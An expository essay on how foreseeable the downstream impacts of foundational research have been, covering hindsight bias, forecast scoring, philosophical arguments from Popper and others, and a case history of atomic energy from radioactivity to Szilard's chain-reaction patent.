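# How foreseeable the consequences of foundational research have been, and what that implies for AI research

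## What it means to foresee the consequences of research, and how that can be tested

Foundational research is work whose main aim is new knowledge or a general method rather than a particular product. Much of it only ever matters to other researchers. Some of it changes how people live, work and fight, often decades later and through many other people's work. Such a later effect on technology or society is a downstream impact of the research, even if the research was only one contribution among many. How much of this impact people can foresee is a practical question for research on artificial intelligence (AI), because laboratories and governments have to decide what to fund and what to hold back based on guesses about where the work will lead.

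The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, which governments use to measure research spending, draws a similar distinction. It defines basic research as work done primarily to acquire new knowledge, "without any particular application or use in view". Foundational research is a slightly wider category, because someone who builds a general method usually has some range of uses in mind. The manual's subcategory of "oriented basic research" is a closer match, because it covers work that researchers expect to help with a broad problem, such as saving energy, without having a specific use in view. The manual also warns against treating its categories as a sequence. Basic research can lead straight to a product, and product development can feed back into basic research, so a forecaster cannot assume that research will pass through a fixed series of stages before it reaches the market.

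### Foreseen and foreseeable, unintended and unanticipated

An impact was foreseen if someone stated it on record before it happened. It was foreseeable if a competent person could have inferred it from what was known at the time, whether or not anyone did. Historians can settle whether an impact was foreseen by checking archives for a letter or article that predicted it. Whether it was foreseeable is much easier to get wrong, because they have to judge what a hypothetical person could have inferred. A recorded prediction may have been a lucky guess that nobody had good grounds to make, and an obvious consequence may have gone unrecorded because nobody had a reason to write it down.

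People can foresee an effect without intending it. A doctor who prescribes a drug does not intend its side effects but expects some of them and accepts the risk. The side effects the doctor expects are unintended but anticipated. Unanticipated effects are ones that the people involved did not expect. The sociologist Robert Merton used "unanticipated" in a 1936 paper, but later writers mostly switched to "unintended", which hides the cases where people expected a harm and went ahead. Scientists who say "we never meant this to happen" may still have expected it.

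### The five parts of a forecast

A full forecast about a piece of research has five parts: the use, the mechanism that makes the use possible, the date, the scale, and the social effect. Technology forecasters usually leave out the social effect. For example, *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a report by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, defines technology forecasting as predicting such things as the invention, timing, performance and rate of diffusion of a useful machine, material or process, but does not list the effects on people's lives.

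A hypothetical case shows why the parts of a prediction need to be scored separately. In 1960 a biologist works out how a marine bacterium makes a glue that sets under water. A colleague predicts in print that surgeons will use it to close wounds by 1970, because it bonds to wet tissue. The colleague also predicts that it will eventually replace stitches in half of all operations in rich countries, and that surgery will become so quick that waiting lists disappear.

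| Part | Forecast in 1960 | What happened | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use | Surgeons close wounds with the glue | They do | Right |
| Mechanism | The glue bonds to wet tissue | It does | Right |
| Date | By 1970 | 1985 | 15 years too early |
| Scale | Half of operations in rich countries | About half, by 1995 | Right |
| Social effect | Waiting lists disappear | Waiting lists grow | Wrong |

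The waiting lists grow because quicker surgery leads doctors to refer more patients for it. A popular history would probably record that a colleague "foresaw surgical glue in 1960" and omit that the forecast's horizon (the time between a forecast and the date it is about) was ten years, while the glue took twenty-five. The growth of the lists was unintended, and the colleague did not anticipate it. It may still have been foreseeable, if economists in 1960 already knew that a quicker service attracts more customers.

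Which errors in a forecast matter depends on who uses it. A company that built a glue factory in 1968 because of a forecast that was right in three parts out of five would have gone bankrupt, but the same forecast would have been useful to a young biologist choosing a field. The National Research Council's committee goes further and argues that a forecast can succeed without being strictly accurate, if the decisions people base on it turn out better than they would have without it. That standard is sensible for a planner but hard to apply to past forecasts, because it requires guessing what people would have decided otherwise.

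### Why memorable stories prove little

Stories about foresight tend to be about either a correct prediction or a famous mistake, such as the physicist Ernest Rutherford's 1933 dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine". Both kinds are poor evidence, partly because people judge the past with hindsight and partly because only some stories survive.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable once it is known. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, count more than 800 papers that feature it, and describe it as an inability to recapture the uncertainty that came before the event. Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiment in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted it as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students in Israel read about 150 words on a British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, then assigned probabilities to four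 possible outcomes. Students who were not told the ending gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Falsely telling students that the Gurkas had won raised the average probability of that outcome from 21.3% to 38.4%. Across four events and 24 comparisons, an outcome was always rated more likely when it was reported as the ending, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

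Fischhoff then asked other students, who also knew an ending, to answer as they would have without it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points too high. The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", and students who believed the British had won rated this far more relevant than students who had read no ending. A historian who knows how a technology turned out can similarly mistake a stray remark in an old notebook for a prediction.

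People's memories of their own predictions are also unreliable. In a study by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, people estimated the probabilities of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When asked weeks or months later to recall their estimates, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they thought had happened. Interviews in which scientists recall what they expected from their work are therefore much weaker evidence than documents from the time.

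The size of the effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated studies, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work, of which one succeeded. In that one, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 participants and found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference; pooling all their comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12. In another experiment, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, likelihood ratings averaged about 61% under hindsight instructions and 50% under foresight instructions. Participants who already knew the outcome were able to lower their estimates when asked for a judgement in foresight, which Fischhoff's students mostly could not do. The bias is probably real,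 but it may not always be large, and people may sometimes be able to correct for it.

Kara-Yakoubian and Spaniol (2024) distinguish two beliefs that are easy to confuse in hindsight: that an event was bound to happen, and that one could have predicted it. Someone can believe that a technology was bound to arrive and also that nobody could have predicted its uses.

Selection bias is the distortion that results from choosing a study's cases by how they turned out. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney's complaint that historians make the existing order look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed". The same bias affects which predictions are remembered, because people repeat the few that came true or failed spectacularly and forget the many that failed quietly.

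A hypothetical example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose the authors predicted a practical use for 200 of 1,000 research projects, and 20 of those 200 led to the predicted use. Of the other 800 projects, another 20 led to a use that nobody had predicted. A historian who studies only the 40 successes will find that scientists foresaw half of them, while one who studies only the 200 predictions will find that 90% failed. Both findings are correct, but the first makes scientists' foresight look good and the second makes it look poor. Comparing all 1,000 projects shows that the predictions did carry information, because projects with a prediction succeeded 10% of the time, against 2.5% for the rest.

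### Baselines and calibration

A forecast can come true without showing any skill. If the cost of a device has halved every five years since 1980, a person who predicts in 2000 that it will halve again by 2005 has only extended the trend. This method, trend extrapolation, often works well, so it makes a useful baseline, a simple rule that a forecast has to beat before the forecaster gets credit for insight. Weather forecasters routinely make this kind of comparison. The WMO's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, a panel under the United Nations' weather agency, defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast, typically chance, the long-run climate, or the assumption that nothing will change.

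When forecasters state probabilities, their forecasts can also be tested for calibration, which is how closely the probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 60% chance, about 60% of them happen.

Take 100 new laboratory techniques, of which 20 will reach the market within ten years. A lazy forecaster who knows only that overall rate gives every technique 20%. This is perfectly calibrated and useless for choosing among them. A better-informed forecaster gives 60% to 20 techniques, of which 12 succeed, and 10% to the remaining 80, of which 8 succeed. Those numbers are calibrated too, and they separate the promising techniques from the rest. A standard measure, the Brier score, captures the difference. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower is better:

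- Lazy forecaster: 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16
- Informed forecaster: (12 × 0.4² + 8 × 0.6² + 8 × 0.9² + 72 × 0.1²) / 100 = 0.12

Skill relative to the baseline is 1 − 0.12/0.16, or 25%. Now suppose a colleague sorts the techniques in the same way but declares the 20 certain to succeed and the 80 certain to fail. The colleague is wrong 16 times and scores 0.16, the same as the baseline, so overconfidence has erased the advantage. The colleague's 84 correct predictions out of 100 are only four more than predicting failure every time would have produced.

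Old predictions about research seldom come with probabilities, and their overall success rate is often unclear. For many of them, we can only mark the parts right or wrong and ask whether a simple rule would have done as well.

### Foreseeability in law

Courts use the word "foreseeable" in a different sense. In American negligence law, a defendant is liable only for harm that was reasonably foreseeable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains that jurors decide this by asking what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected, given what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. When judging whether the defendant was careless, most state courts do not require the exact injury to have been foreseeable. Abungu gives the example of two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they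 were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers. However, in the *Palsgraf* case of 1928, a railway guard accidentally caused a package of fireworks to fall and explode, which injured a distant bystander, and the court held that the railway owed her no duty of care because harm to her was not reasonably predictable.

Taking care requires noticing harms that might happen, including those a forecaster would call unlikely. Suppose a new chemical has a 5% chance of poisoning a river. The right forecast is that it probably won't. A court could still find the poisoning foreseeable, because a 5% chance of severe harm is reason enough to take an inexpensive precaution. So people can be at fault for failing to guard against a harm even if nobody could have predicted that it would happen.

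Abungu writes about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps with little or no human supervision. In one hypothetical, an agent scheduling a hospital's operations wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer may argue that no reasonable developer could have anticipated this precise failure, and in some states that argument could end the case before a jury hears it. Abungu proposes that judges deciding whether the developer owed a duty of care should treat all personal injuries from an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) as one foreseeable category. Jurors would still decide whether the developer was careless and whether the harm was too remote. His main reason is that developers chose opaque designs to improve performance, so they should not be able to use the resulting unpredictability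 as a defence.

The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating have objected to dropping foreseeability from the question of duty because, they argue, liability for unforeseeable harms will produce little extra precaution. Abungu partly accepts this objection, but replies that developers might respond to such liability by making their models more transparent, and that compensating victims matters too.

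The category's breadth makes sense for a court deciding who owes a duty to whom, but it makes the category weak as a forecast. The prediction that "some agent will injure someone, somehow" is very likely to come true, yet it doesn't help a hospital work out which part of its schedule to check.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theoretical arguments can show that some predictions are impossible in principle, but not how often real ones fail. Case histories can establish who wrote what and when, but a handful of them cannot give a success rate. Tracing studies follow the links between research and later technologies, backward or forward in time, and can measure the delays and the number of steps in between. Those that start from successful technologies have selection bias. Forecast audits, which score old forecasts against what happened, do give a success rate, but only for the questions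 that somebody thought to ask. Statistical prediction is the easiest to test against a baseline, but it works only on what people can count. AI forecasts can often be checked quickly, since many concern scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) only a year or two ahead, but these scores do not measure social effects.

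## Arguments from theory about whether the uses of new knowledge can be predicted

Some philosophers and social scientists have argued that certain predictions about research are impossible in principle. Karl Popper made the best-known of these arguments in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which attacked Marxists and others who thought they had found laws of history. His argument depends on whether anyone can predict scientific discoveries.

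### Popper's argument

*Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog essay, quotes the argument from Popper's preface. In shortened form it runs:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the argument with the example of Thomas Malthus, the English economist who predicted around 1800 that population would outgrow the food supply. Malthus based his prediction on the farming methods of his day and could not have known how much later discoveries would increase harvests.

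Most of the dispute is about whether future scientific knowledge can be predicted. Popper argued that it can't, remarking that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He accepted that this was not a proof and later offered a formal proof, which concludes that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, if a computer works out today the answer it was going to reach tomorrow, it has reached that answer today and has not predicted a future result.

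*Popper and the Course of History*, an essay on Mises Wire, a free-market institute's website, objects that Popper's remark is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and do not know now, then nobody knows it now. The essay compares this to a professor who tells a class that they will miss some exam questions, because nobody can answer a question whose answer they don't know. The professor's reason doesn't establish that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, only evidence can show whether people will discover important things that nobody now expects. The essay concedes that the historical evidence that they will is overwhelming, so Popper's conclusion is probably right even if logic alone does not guarantee it.

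People can also know part of a discovery in advance. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev used a gap in his periodic table to predict an unknown element with an atomic weight of about 68 and a density about six times that of water. Four years later a French chemist found gallium, for which the modern figures are 69.7 and 5.9. Mendeleev could not have predicted gallium's main uses today, in computer chips and light-emitting diodes, because they depend on semiconductor physics, which did not exist in 1871. Popper's argument applies to uses like these, which need further discoveries, but not to uses that need only the new finding and existing knowledge.

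Popper limited the argument in the same preface. He said it allowed predictions that certain developments will occur under certain conditions, such as those economists make, and ruled out predictions only to the extent that new knowledge influences the outcome.

### MacIntyre and the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre applied similar reasoning to inventions in *After Virtue* (1981). The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*, a magazine's summary of the book, gives his example of the wheel, which nobody could have predicted without inventing it in the process:

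1. To predict an invention, a person has to say what it is.
2. Saying what a radically new invention is amounts to inventing it.
3. Therefore nobody can predict a radically new invention that has yet to be invented.

The argument works for the wheel, because having the idea is most of the achievement, but not for inventions that are easy to describe and hard to make. People described flying machines for centuries before anyone built one. Mises Wire points out that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a set.

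A doctor in 1850 could have wished for a way to see broken bones through the skin. The physicist Wilhelm Röntgen supplied one in 1895, when he discovered X-rays while experimenting with electricity in glass tubes, and doctors began using them on patients within weeks of his publication. The need was foreseeable decades earlier and the use was obvious almost at once, but nobody could have predicted that this line of research would meet the need. This is a particular problem for people deciding which foundational research to fund or restrict, because they start from the research and have to guess which needs it will meet.

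MacIntyre gave three more reasons why human affairs are unpredictable. People cannot predict some of their own future decisions, they act strategically in response to one another, and trivial accidents can have large effects. He had already argued in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972) that attempts at scientific explanation in the social sciences are bound to fail, because their subject matter is not predictable enough. But he was attacking officials and managers who claimed to have laws of human behaviour, and he accepted that people can make more modest predictions and need them to plan their lives.

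### What people can know about a discovery before anyone makes it

Neither argument stops anyone from estimating whether a discovery is possible, how likely it is, or roughly when it will come.

Physical laws settle some questions of possibility. No design for a perpetual motion machine will work, whatever engineers learn. Calculation can also show that something is achievable long before anyone can build it. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation that gives a rocket's gain in speed:

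Δv = u × ln(m₀/m₁)

Here u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass at launch and m₁ is its mass once the fuel has run out. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including losses to gravity and air. With liquid hydrogen and oxygen, the fuels Tsiolkovsky proposed, the exhaust leaves at about 4.4 km/s, so the rocket must weigh about 8.5 times as much at launch as when it is empty. That is difficult but clearly possible. The equation gives no date for reaching orbit, and the first satellite went up 54 years later.

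Simultaneous discovery provides some evidence about how likely a discovery is. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including the calculus and the telephone. If several people make the same discovery at about the same time, it probably depended more on the state of knowledge than on one person's genius. A forecaster can then estimate the chance of a discovery by considering how many capable groups are working on the problem. Suppose 30 laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of solving it within ten years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, although nobody can say which one will or how.

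This reasoning depends on the 30 laboratories being independent. They may all share a mistaken assumption, in which case they will fail together. Ogburn and Thomas also started from successes, so their list leaves out problems that many people worked on at the same time without success, such as turning lead into gold by chemistry. Even an invention that was bound to arrive may have had uses that nobody could have predicted.

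Extrapolating a steady trend is most useful for predicting when something will happen. It is compatible with Popper's argument, because it predicts how much cheaper or better a technology will get without predicting what engineers will have to learn to improve it.

### Rosenberg: why uses stay uncertain after an invention works

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in the 1990s that much of the uncertainty about an invention's uses remains even after the inventor has a working device.

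New technologies usually start out so crude that it is hard to see what better versions will be good for. Many begin as solutions to one narrow problem. Early steam engines pumped water out of mines, and they drove factories, trains and ships only after a long series of improvements. People also tend to picture a new technology as part of the existing system. Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to connect points that a wire could not, such as a ship and the shore, and did not foresee broadcasting to millions of listeners. Even a device that works well has to be worth its price to someone, while the older technologies it competes with keep improving.

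Rosenberg's most important reason is that many inventions need other inventions before they become useful. The laser, one of his examples, did little for telephone companies until other people made glass fibres clear enough to carry its light over long distances. This makes Popper's abstract point more concrete, because the undiscovered knowledge that a forecaster lacks is often about an entirely different technology.

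Rosenberg's striking examples may reflect selection bias, but his point about complementary inventions explains how someone can be confident that an invention will matter without knowing what it will be used for. Suppose a new material has 40 possible uses, and each use needs three further inventions, each with a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. Any particular use then has only a 12.5% chance of becoming possible in that time, so a forecaster who names one will probably be wrong. But if the uses are independent, the chance that at least one becomes possible is over 99%.

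### Merton: why people miss consequences

Popper and Rosenberg explain failures of foresight by what people could not have known. Robert Merton's 1936 paper, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", also covers consequences that people could have expected if they had looked. He gave five sources:

- Ignorance. People never have complete information, and collecting more takes time that they may reasonably want to spend on something else.
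- Error, especially the assumption that an action which worked before will work again in new circumstances.
- Immediate interest. Someone may want the intended result so much that they never consider what else will follow.
- Basic values. People may feel obliged to act in a certain way whatever the consequences. Merton's example was the Protestants who worked hard and lived frugally out of religious duty, and so built up the wealth that later undermined their austerity.
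- Self-defeating prediction. Publishing a prediction changes what people do, and so may prevent it from coming true.

Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, cites a clear case of error. A hospital introduced a computer system for doctors' orders to reduce medical mistakes, but patient deaths rose because the system did not work in real conditions as its designers had expected. Andrews also notes that people sometimes treat a failure to anticipate harm as a moral lapse when the cause may equally be a lack of competence or poor incentives. The cause matters because better forecasting methods can reduce ignorance and error, but will do little for a laboratory that is racing a rival and doesn't want to know about side effects.

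Predictions can defeat themselves by changing what people do, which makes old forecasts hard to score. Merton's example was Marx, whose warnings about workers' growing misery helped persuade workers to organise, which slowed the process he had predicted. McDonough adds that capitalists could also read Marx and change their practices to avoid a revolution. When people act on a warning and the predicted harm doesn't occur, the outcome alone doesn't show whether the warning helped prevent it or was a false alarm.

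### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge combined the difficulty of early prediction with a second problem, the cost of late correction:

1. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they cannot yet know its harmful effects.
2. By the time the harms are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.
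3. Therefore society tends to lack either the knowledge or the power to control a technology well.

Both premises have exceptions. Leaded petrol is an exception to the first, because knowledge of its danger was available early. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and in 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned publicly that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before people noticed the gradual poisoning. Governments still took about half a century to begin phasing lead out. Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, are an exception to the second. Chemists discovered only in 1974, after more than 40 years of use, that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Yet governments agreed to restrict them in 1987, partly because manufacturers could develop substitutes.

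Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can detect early and correct cheaply, and keeping alternatives available, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Andrews similarly wants developers to observe and test a technology early in its deployment. He thinks the usual tools, such as lawsuits and regulation after harm occurs, are practical because they rest on evidence, but they do not protect the people harmed first. Waiting for evidence also works less well for software, because a company can send an update to millions of users in a day.

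### Conditional forecasts and Nordmann's objection

A conditional forecast has the form "if X becomes possible, then Y will follow". It does not predict whether or when X will happen, which is often the least predictable part. Andrews explains that such a forecast needs a model of cause and effect good enough to infer Y from X, and that simple physical systems are easier to model this way than technologies embedded in a society.

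Arthur C. Clarke's 1945 proposal for communication satellites is a good example. Clarke calculated that if rockets could place three stations about 36,000 km above the equator, the stations would keep pace with the Earth's rotation and could relay radio signals to almost the whole planet. He guessed that this might be half a century away, but the first satellite reached that orbit in 1964, 19 years later. He also expected the stations to have crews, partly to replace radio valves that burned out. The transistor, which physicists demonstrated in 1947, made that unnecessary. Clarke had used known physics to predict the satellites' use and mechanism correctly, but he had not foreseen the invention that would remove this need for a crew.

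The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected in 2007 to the way ethicists use such conditionals. His main target was writing about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, and the enhanced human bodies and minds that it might make possible. His argument can be put like this:

1. Ethicists begin by saying that if a technology became possible, it would raise a certain moral problem.
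2. They then discuss the problem as though the technology were on its way, often with no better support than that it breaks no law of nature.
3. People have a limited amount of ethical concern to spend.
4. Therefore speculative ethics draws concern away from the technologies that people are actually building.

Nordmann is right that the "if" tends to disappear. If a technology has a 5% chance of arriving and would then have an 80% chance of causing a certain harm, the chance of harm by that route is 4%. But an article that opens with "if" and then discusses the harm at length can leave readers thinking the chance is 80%.

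Defenders of anticipatory ethics, which tries to identify moral problems early enough to influence a technology's design, can reply by limiting it to plausible extensions of existing technology, used in institutions similar to today's. They can treat anything further away as beyond the "technological horizon". Within that horizon, they can look for features of a technology that make particular harms more likely, without having to predict how society will turn out. For example, if AI agents become reliable enough to shop and book travel for most people, and a few large companies control the platforms on which the agents run, those companies will probably gain power over their users. Designers and regulators can work on that problem now, even if no one can predict when it will arise.

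The defenders also doubt that people have a fixed amount of concern, since attention to one problem may increase attention to a related one. Nordmann did not settle this empirical question. The defenders add that early warnings can work. For example, researchers showed that machine-learning systems used to make decisions about people could discriminate against minorities, and proposed ways to reduce the bias. If the resulting harm has been smaller than their papers suggested, the warnings may deserve some of the credit, though this argument faces the same difficulty as Merton's self-defeating predictions.

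These replies are weakest for AI that would speed up scientific discovery across many fields. Some defenders think even its effects are near enough to foresee, because they expect such systems to resemble current ones and to arrive while institutions are still much as they are today. Even if both assumptions are true, the main effects would be hard to predict, because they would depend on what the systems discovered. A forecaster could reasonably predict that cheaper and faster research will put more pressure on the people who test and regulate new drugs, but not what those drugs will be.

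## Case history: atomic energy from radioactivity to fission

Physicists discussed atomic power and atomic bombs for almost forty years before anyone found the reaction that made them possible. Much of this discussion is on record because the people involved were famous and newspapers liked the subject. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces it from the discovery of radioactivity to the end of 1939, in enough detail to check who got which part of the forecast right, and when.

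### Known energy, but no way to release it

Henri Becquerel discovered in 1896 that uranium gives off radiation without any outside source of energy. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium, which is far more radioactive, stays slightly warmer than its surroundings. Its atoms held much more energy than any fuel. Newspapers calculated that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world, and the chemist Henry Bolton had wondered in 1900 whether cyclists would soon light their lamps with it. Radium was never put to either use, but it was used to treat cancer and to make watch dials glow in the dark.

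The chemist Frederick Soddy gave the first public warning about atomic energy. In 1903 he described the earth as "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might need only a detonator. The next year he explained that such an explosion had no way to spread, because a radioactive atom breaks up without affecting its neighbours, whereas in a chemical explosive each molecule that breaks up sets off others. In 1915 he estimated that a pound of matter could release as much energy as 150 tons of dynamite, and argued that people had to learn to live without war.

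Soddy was right about the use and roughly right about the scale, but he offered no mechanism or date. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kg of uranium and released as much energy as about 13,000 tons of TNT (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*), or about 90 tons per pound. Soddy was close partly by luck, because splitting a uranium atom releases far more energy than its radioactive decay does, but under 2% of the atoms in the bomb split.

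In his 1905 Nobel lecture, Pierre Curie warned that radium could become "very dangerous in criminal hands". He had just described how it burns healthy tissue and can paralyse or kill. He was right about that harm, and he expected humanity to gain more than it lost from the new knowledge. His warning did not mention atomic weapons or how they would work, although it can easily be mistaken for a forecast of the bomb.

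The chemist William Ramsay came closer in 1911. He told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that radium would be an unheard-of explosive if it gave up its energy as fast as guncotton, and a source of power if people could control the rate. He added that the world had too little radium for this to matter much, unless someone found "some form of catalyser" that made ordinary elements change faster too. Ramsay was right about both uses but not the mechanism, because reactors and bombs split atoms instead of speeding up their decay. Soddy (1912), in *Transmutation, a Vital Problem of the Future*, expected the material products of turning one element into another to matter little more than the products of combustion, but one such product, plutonium, was the explosive in the Nagasaki bomb.

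H. G. Wells put atomic bombs into his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time* (1914), in Scientific American, traced the idea to Soddy's popular book on radium. Wells correctly predicted that people would use atomic energy to destroy cities, but he got the mechanism wrong, again assuming faster decay, and set his atomic war in 1956, eleven years after the real bombs. He also overestimated the scale, since his bombs destroy the world's great cities. The social effect in the novel is that the survivors form a world government and abolish war.

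By the early 1920s physicists could calculate how much energy atoms could release without knowing how to release it. Francis Aston had measured the weights of atoms precisely enough to show that four hydrogen atoms weigh more than the one helium atom they could form. Einstein's E = mc² gives the energy equivalent of the missing mass. Aston calculated in 1922 that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back.

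Nobody had a comparable method for predicting the date, and guesses varied widely. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that people would certainly control atomic energy, perhaps soon and perhaps in a century. Two years later the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane expected it to come after travel to the moon, but the first reactor ran in 1942, 27 years before the first moon landing. The American physicist Robert Millikan thought atomic energy would never supply much power. He argued from Aston's data that the elements able to release energy by breaking up make up less than 1% of all matter. Badash and colleagues point out that his figure was sound but his conclusion didn't follow, because 1% of the part of the earth's crust that people can mine is still an enormous amount.

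### Rutherford's energy balance

Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, spent much of his career discouraging this kind of speculation. He wrote in 1904 that an enormous amount of energy would be available if anyone could control the rate of decay, but ten years later he said that the control Wells had imagined "does not at present seem at all promising".

Then two discoveries came out of his own laboratory in Cambridge in 1932. James Chadwick identified the neutron, an uncharged particle found in the nucleus. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton built a machine that fired positively charged protons at lithium and split its nuclei in two. Newspapers responded by promising an end to manual labour.

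Rutherford replied at the British Association in September 1933. According to the *New York Times*, he said that anyone who thought people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was "talking moonshine". That qualifier limits the claim to 1933, when it was true, but not every report includes it. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, quotes the London *Times* as reporting that Rutherford dismissed anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms. According to A. S. Eve's 1939 biography, he added that people were "not likely ever" to get commercially valuable energy this way, so it is uncertain how far he meant to limit the claim.

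His reasoning is clearer in a lecture from January 1936. When a proton splits a lithium nucleus, the reaction releases about 17 million electron volts (the unit physicists use for the energy of single particles). But only about one proton in 100 million hits a nucleus and splits it. With protons of one million electron volts each, the balance is:

- Energy spent: 100,000,000 × 1 million = 10¹⁴ electron volts
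- Energy released: 1 × 17 million = 1.7 × 10⁷ electron volts

The machine uses about six million times as much energy as it gets back. It would break even only if one proton in 17 reacted with a lithium nucleus. Ernest Lawrence, who was building accelerators in California, called this "purely a matter of marksmanship", but better aim does not help much, because a nucleus is tiny and repels protons, and most protons lose their energy to the surrounding electrons. Nobody has since built a power station that fires protons at lithium, and Rutherford was right about the reactions he knew.

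His calculation assumes that every projectile takes outside energy to produce, but a branching chain reaction makes its own projectiles. Suppose a neutron splits a nucleus, the split releases two neutrons, and each of those splits another nucleus. The number of splits doubles each round, so the total after n rounds is 2ⁿ − 1. Suppose also that supplying the first neutron takes 10¹⁴ electron volts, as much as each of Rutherford's successful protons required, and that each split releases 200 million, the figure for uranium. The reaction recovers the initial energy after 500,000 splits, a total it passes in round 19. If nothing interrupted it, it would split every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium used in the Hiroshima bomb, by about round 81. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, estimated 2.6 billionths of a second per round, so this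 would take about a fifth of a millionth of a second.

In practice, some neutrons escape or are absorbed without splitting anything, so whether the reaction grows or dies out depends on how many neutrons from each split cause another. If the average is 1.1, a hundred neutrons become nearly 12,000 after 50 rounds, while at 0.9 fewer than one is left. The case for atomic energy depended on whether this average was above or below 1, and nobody could measure it without first finding a suitable reaction.

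The historian John Jenkin has argued, according to Backreaction, that Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy to postpone a terrible weapon. *Atomic Anatomy*, in Science News, also defends Rutherford as someone who understood the atom's energy and feared its early release. His own remarks give this view some support. In 1916 he said he hoped nobody would succeed in releasing the energy until people had learned to live in peace, and around 1930 he told a senior defence official that nuclear research might one day matter to the country's security.

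But he wrote privately to an old friend in 1922 that he slept soundly, because if atoms could set off a general disintegration, it would have happened long ago. And in the 1936 lecture he said that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities", if anyone could produce enough of them using little energy. That would have been an odd thing to say if he was trying to hide the route to a bomb. He probably meant what he said about accelerators and was less sure about neutrons.

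### Szilard's patent

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when Hitler came to power, was in London when he read about Rutherford's speech, which annoyed him. He had read Wells's novel the year before. That autumn he thought of a chain reaction carried by neutrons, and in 1934 he applied for a patent on it. He later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and it stayed secret until 1949.

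Szilard's admirers often treat this as the invention of the atomic bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein went through the patent in 2014 on his blog, Restricted Data, and came to a much more mixed verdict. Szilard was right that neutrons were the particles to use, since nuclei do not repel them, and right that one reaction could trigger the next. He also worked out parts of a power plant, including how to draw off the heat. But he did not know what the fuel would be, and the reactions he proposed would not have worked:

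- In one scheme, carbon absorbs a pair of neutrons stuck together and releases a single neutron. Beryllium absorbs that and releases another pair. Each step produces only one successor, so the reaction never grows. It also needs pairs of neutrons that hold together, and they don't.
- In another, beryllium absorbs one neutron and releases two. That would branch, but each reaction uses up 1.67 million electron volts instead of releasing energy.

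In a patent application from March 1934, Szilard named uranium and thorium as elements that might sustain a chain reaction of ordinary neutrons. He chose them because they are radioactive, but radioactivity alone does not show that an element can sustain such a reaction. He had no experimental evidence that any element could, and Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable for people in 1934 to dismiss him as something of a crank.

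A commenter called Gene, who had studied the patents closely, objected to this. Rutherford had suggested in 1920 that neutrons might come in multiples, so the idea was respectable. By the atomic masses published at the time, the beryllium reaction should have released energy, and the error was in other people's measurements. Patent applicants write broadly on purpose, so the apparent confusion may be good drafting. Szilard also wrote that he could produce an explosion if the material was thicker than a critical value, and uranium was the right element.

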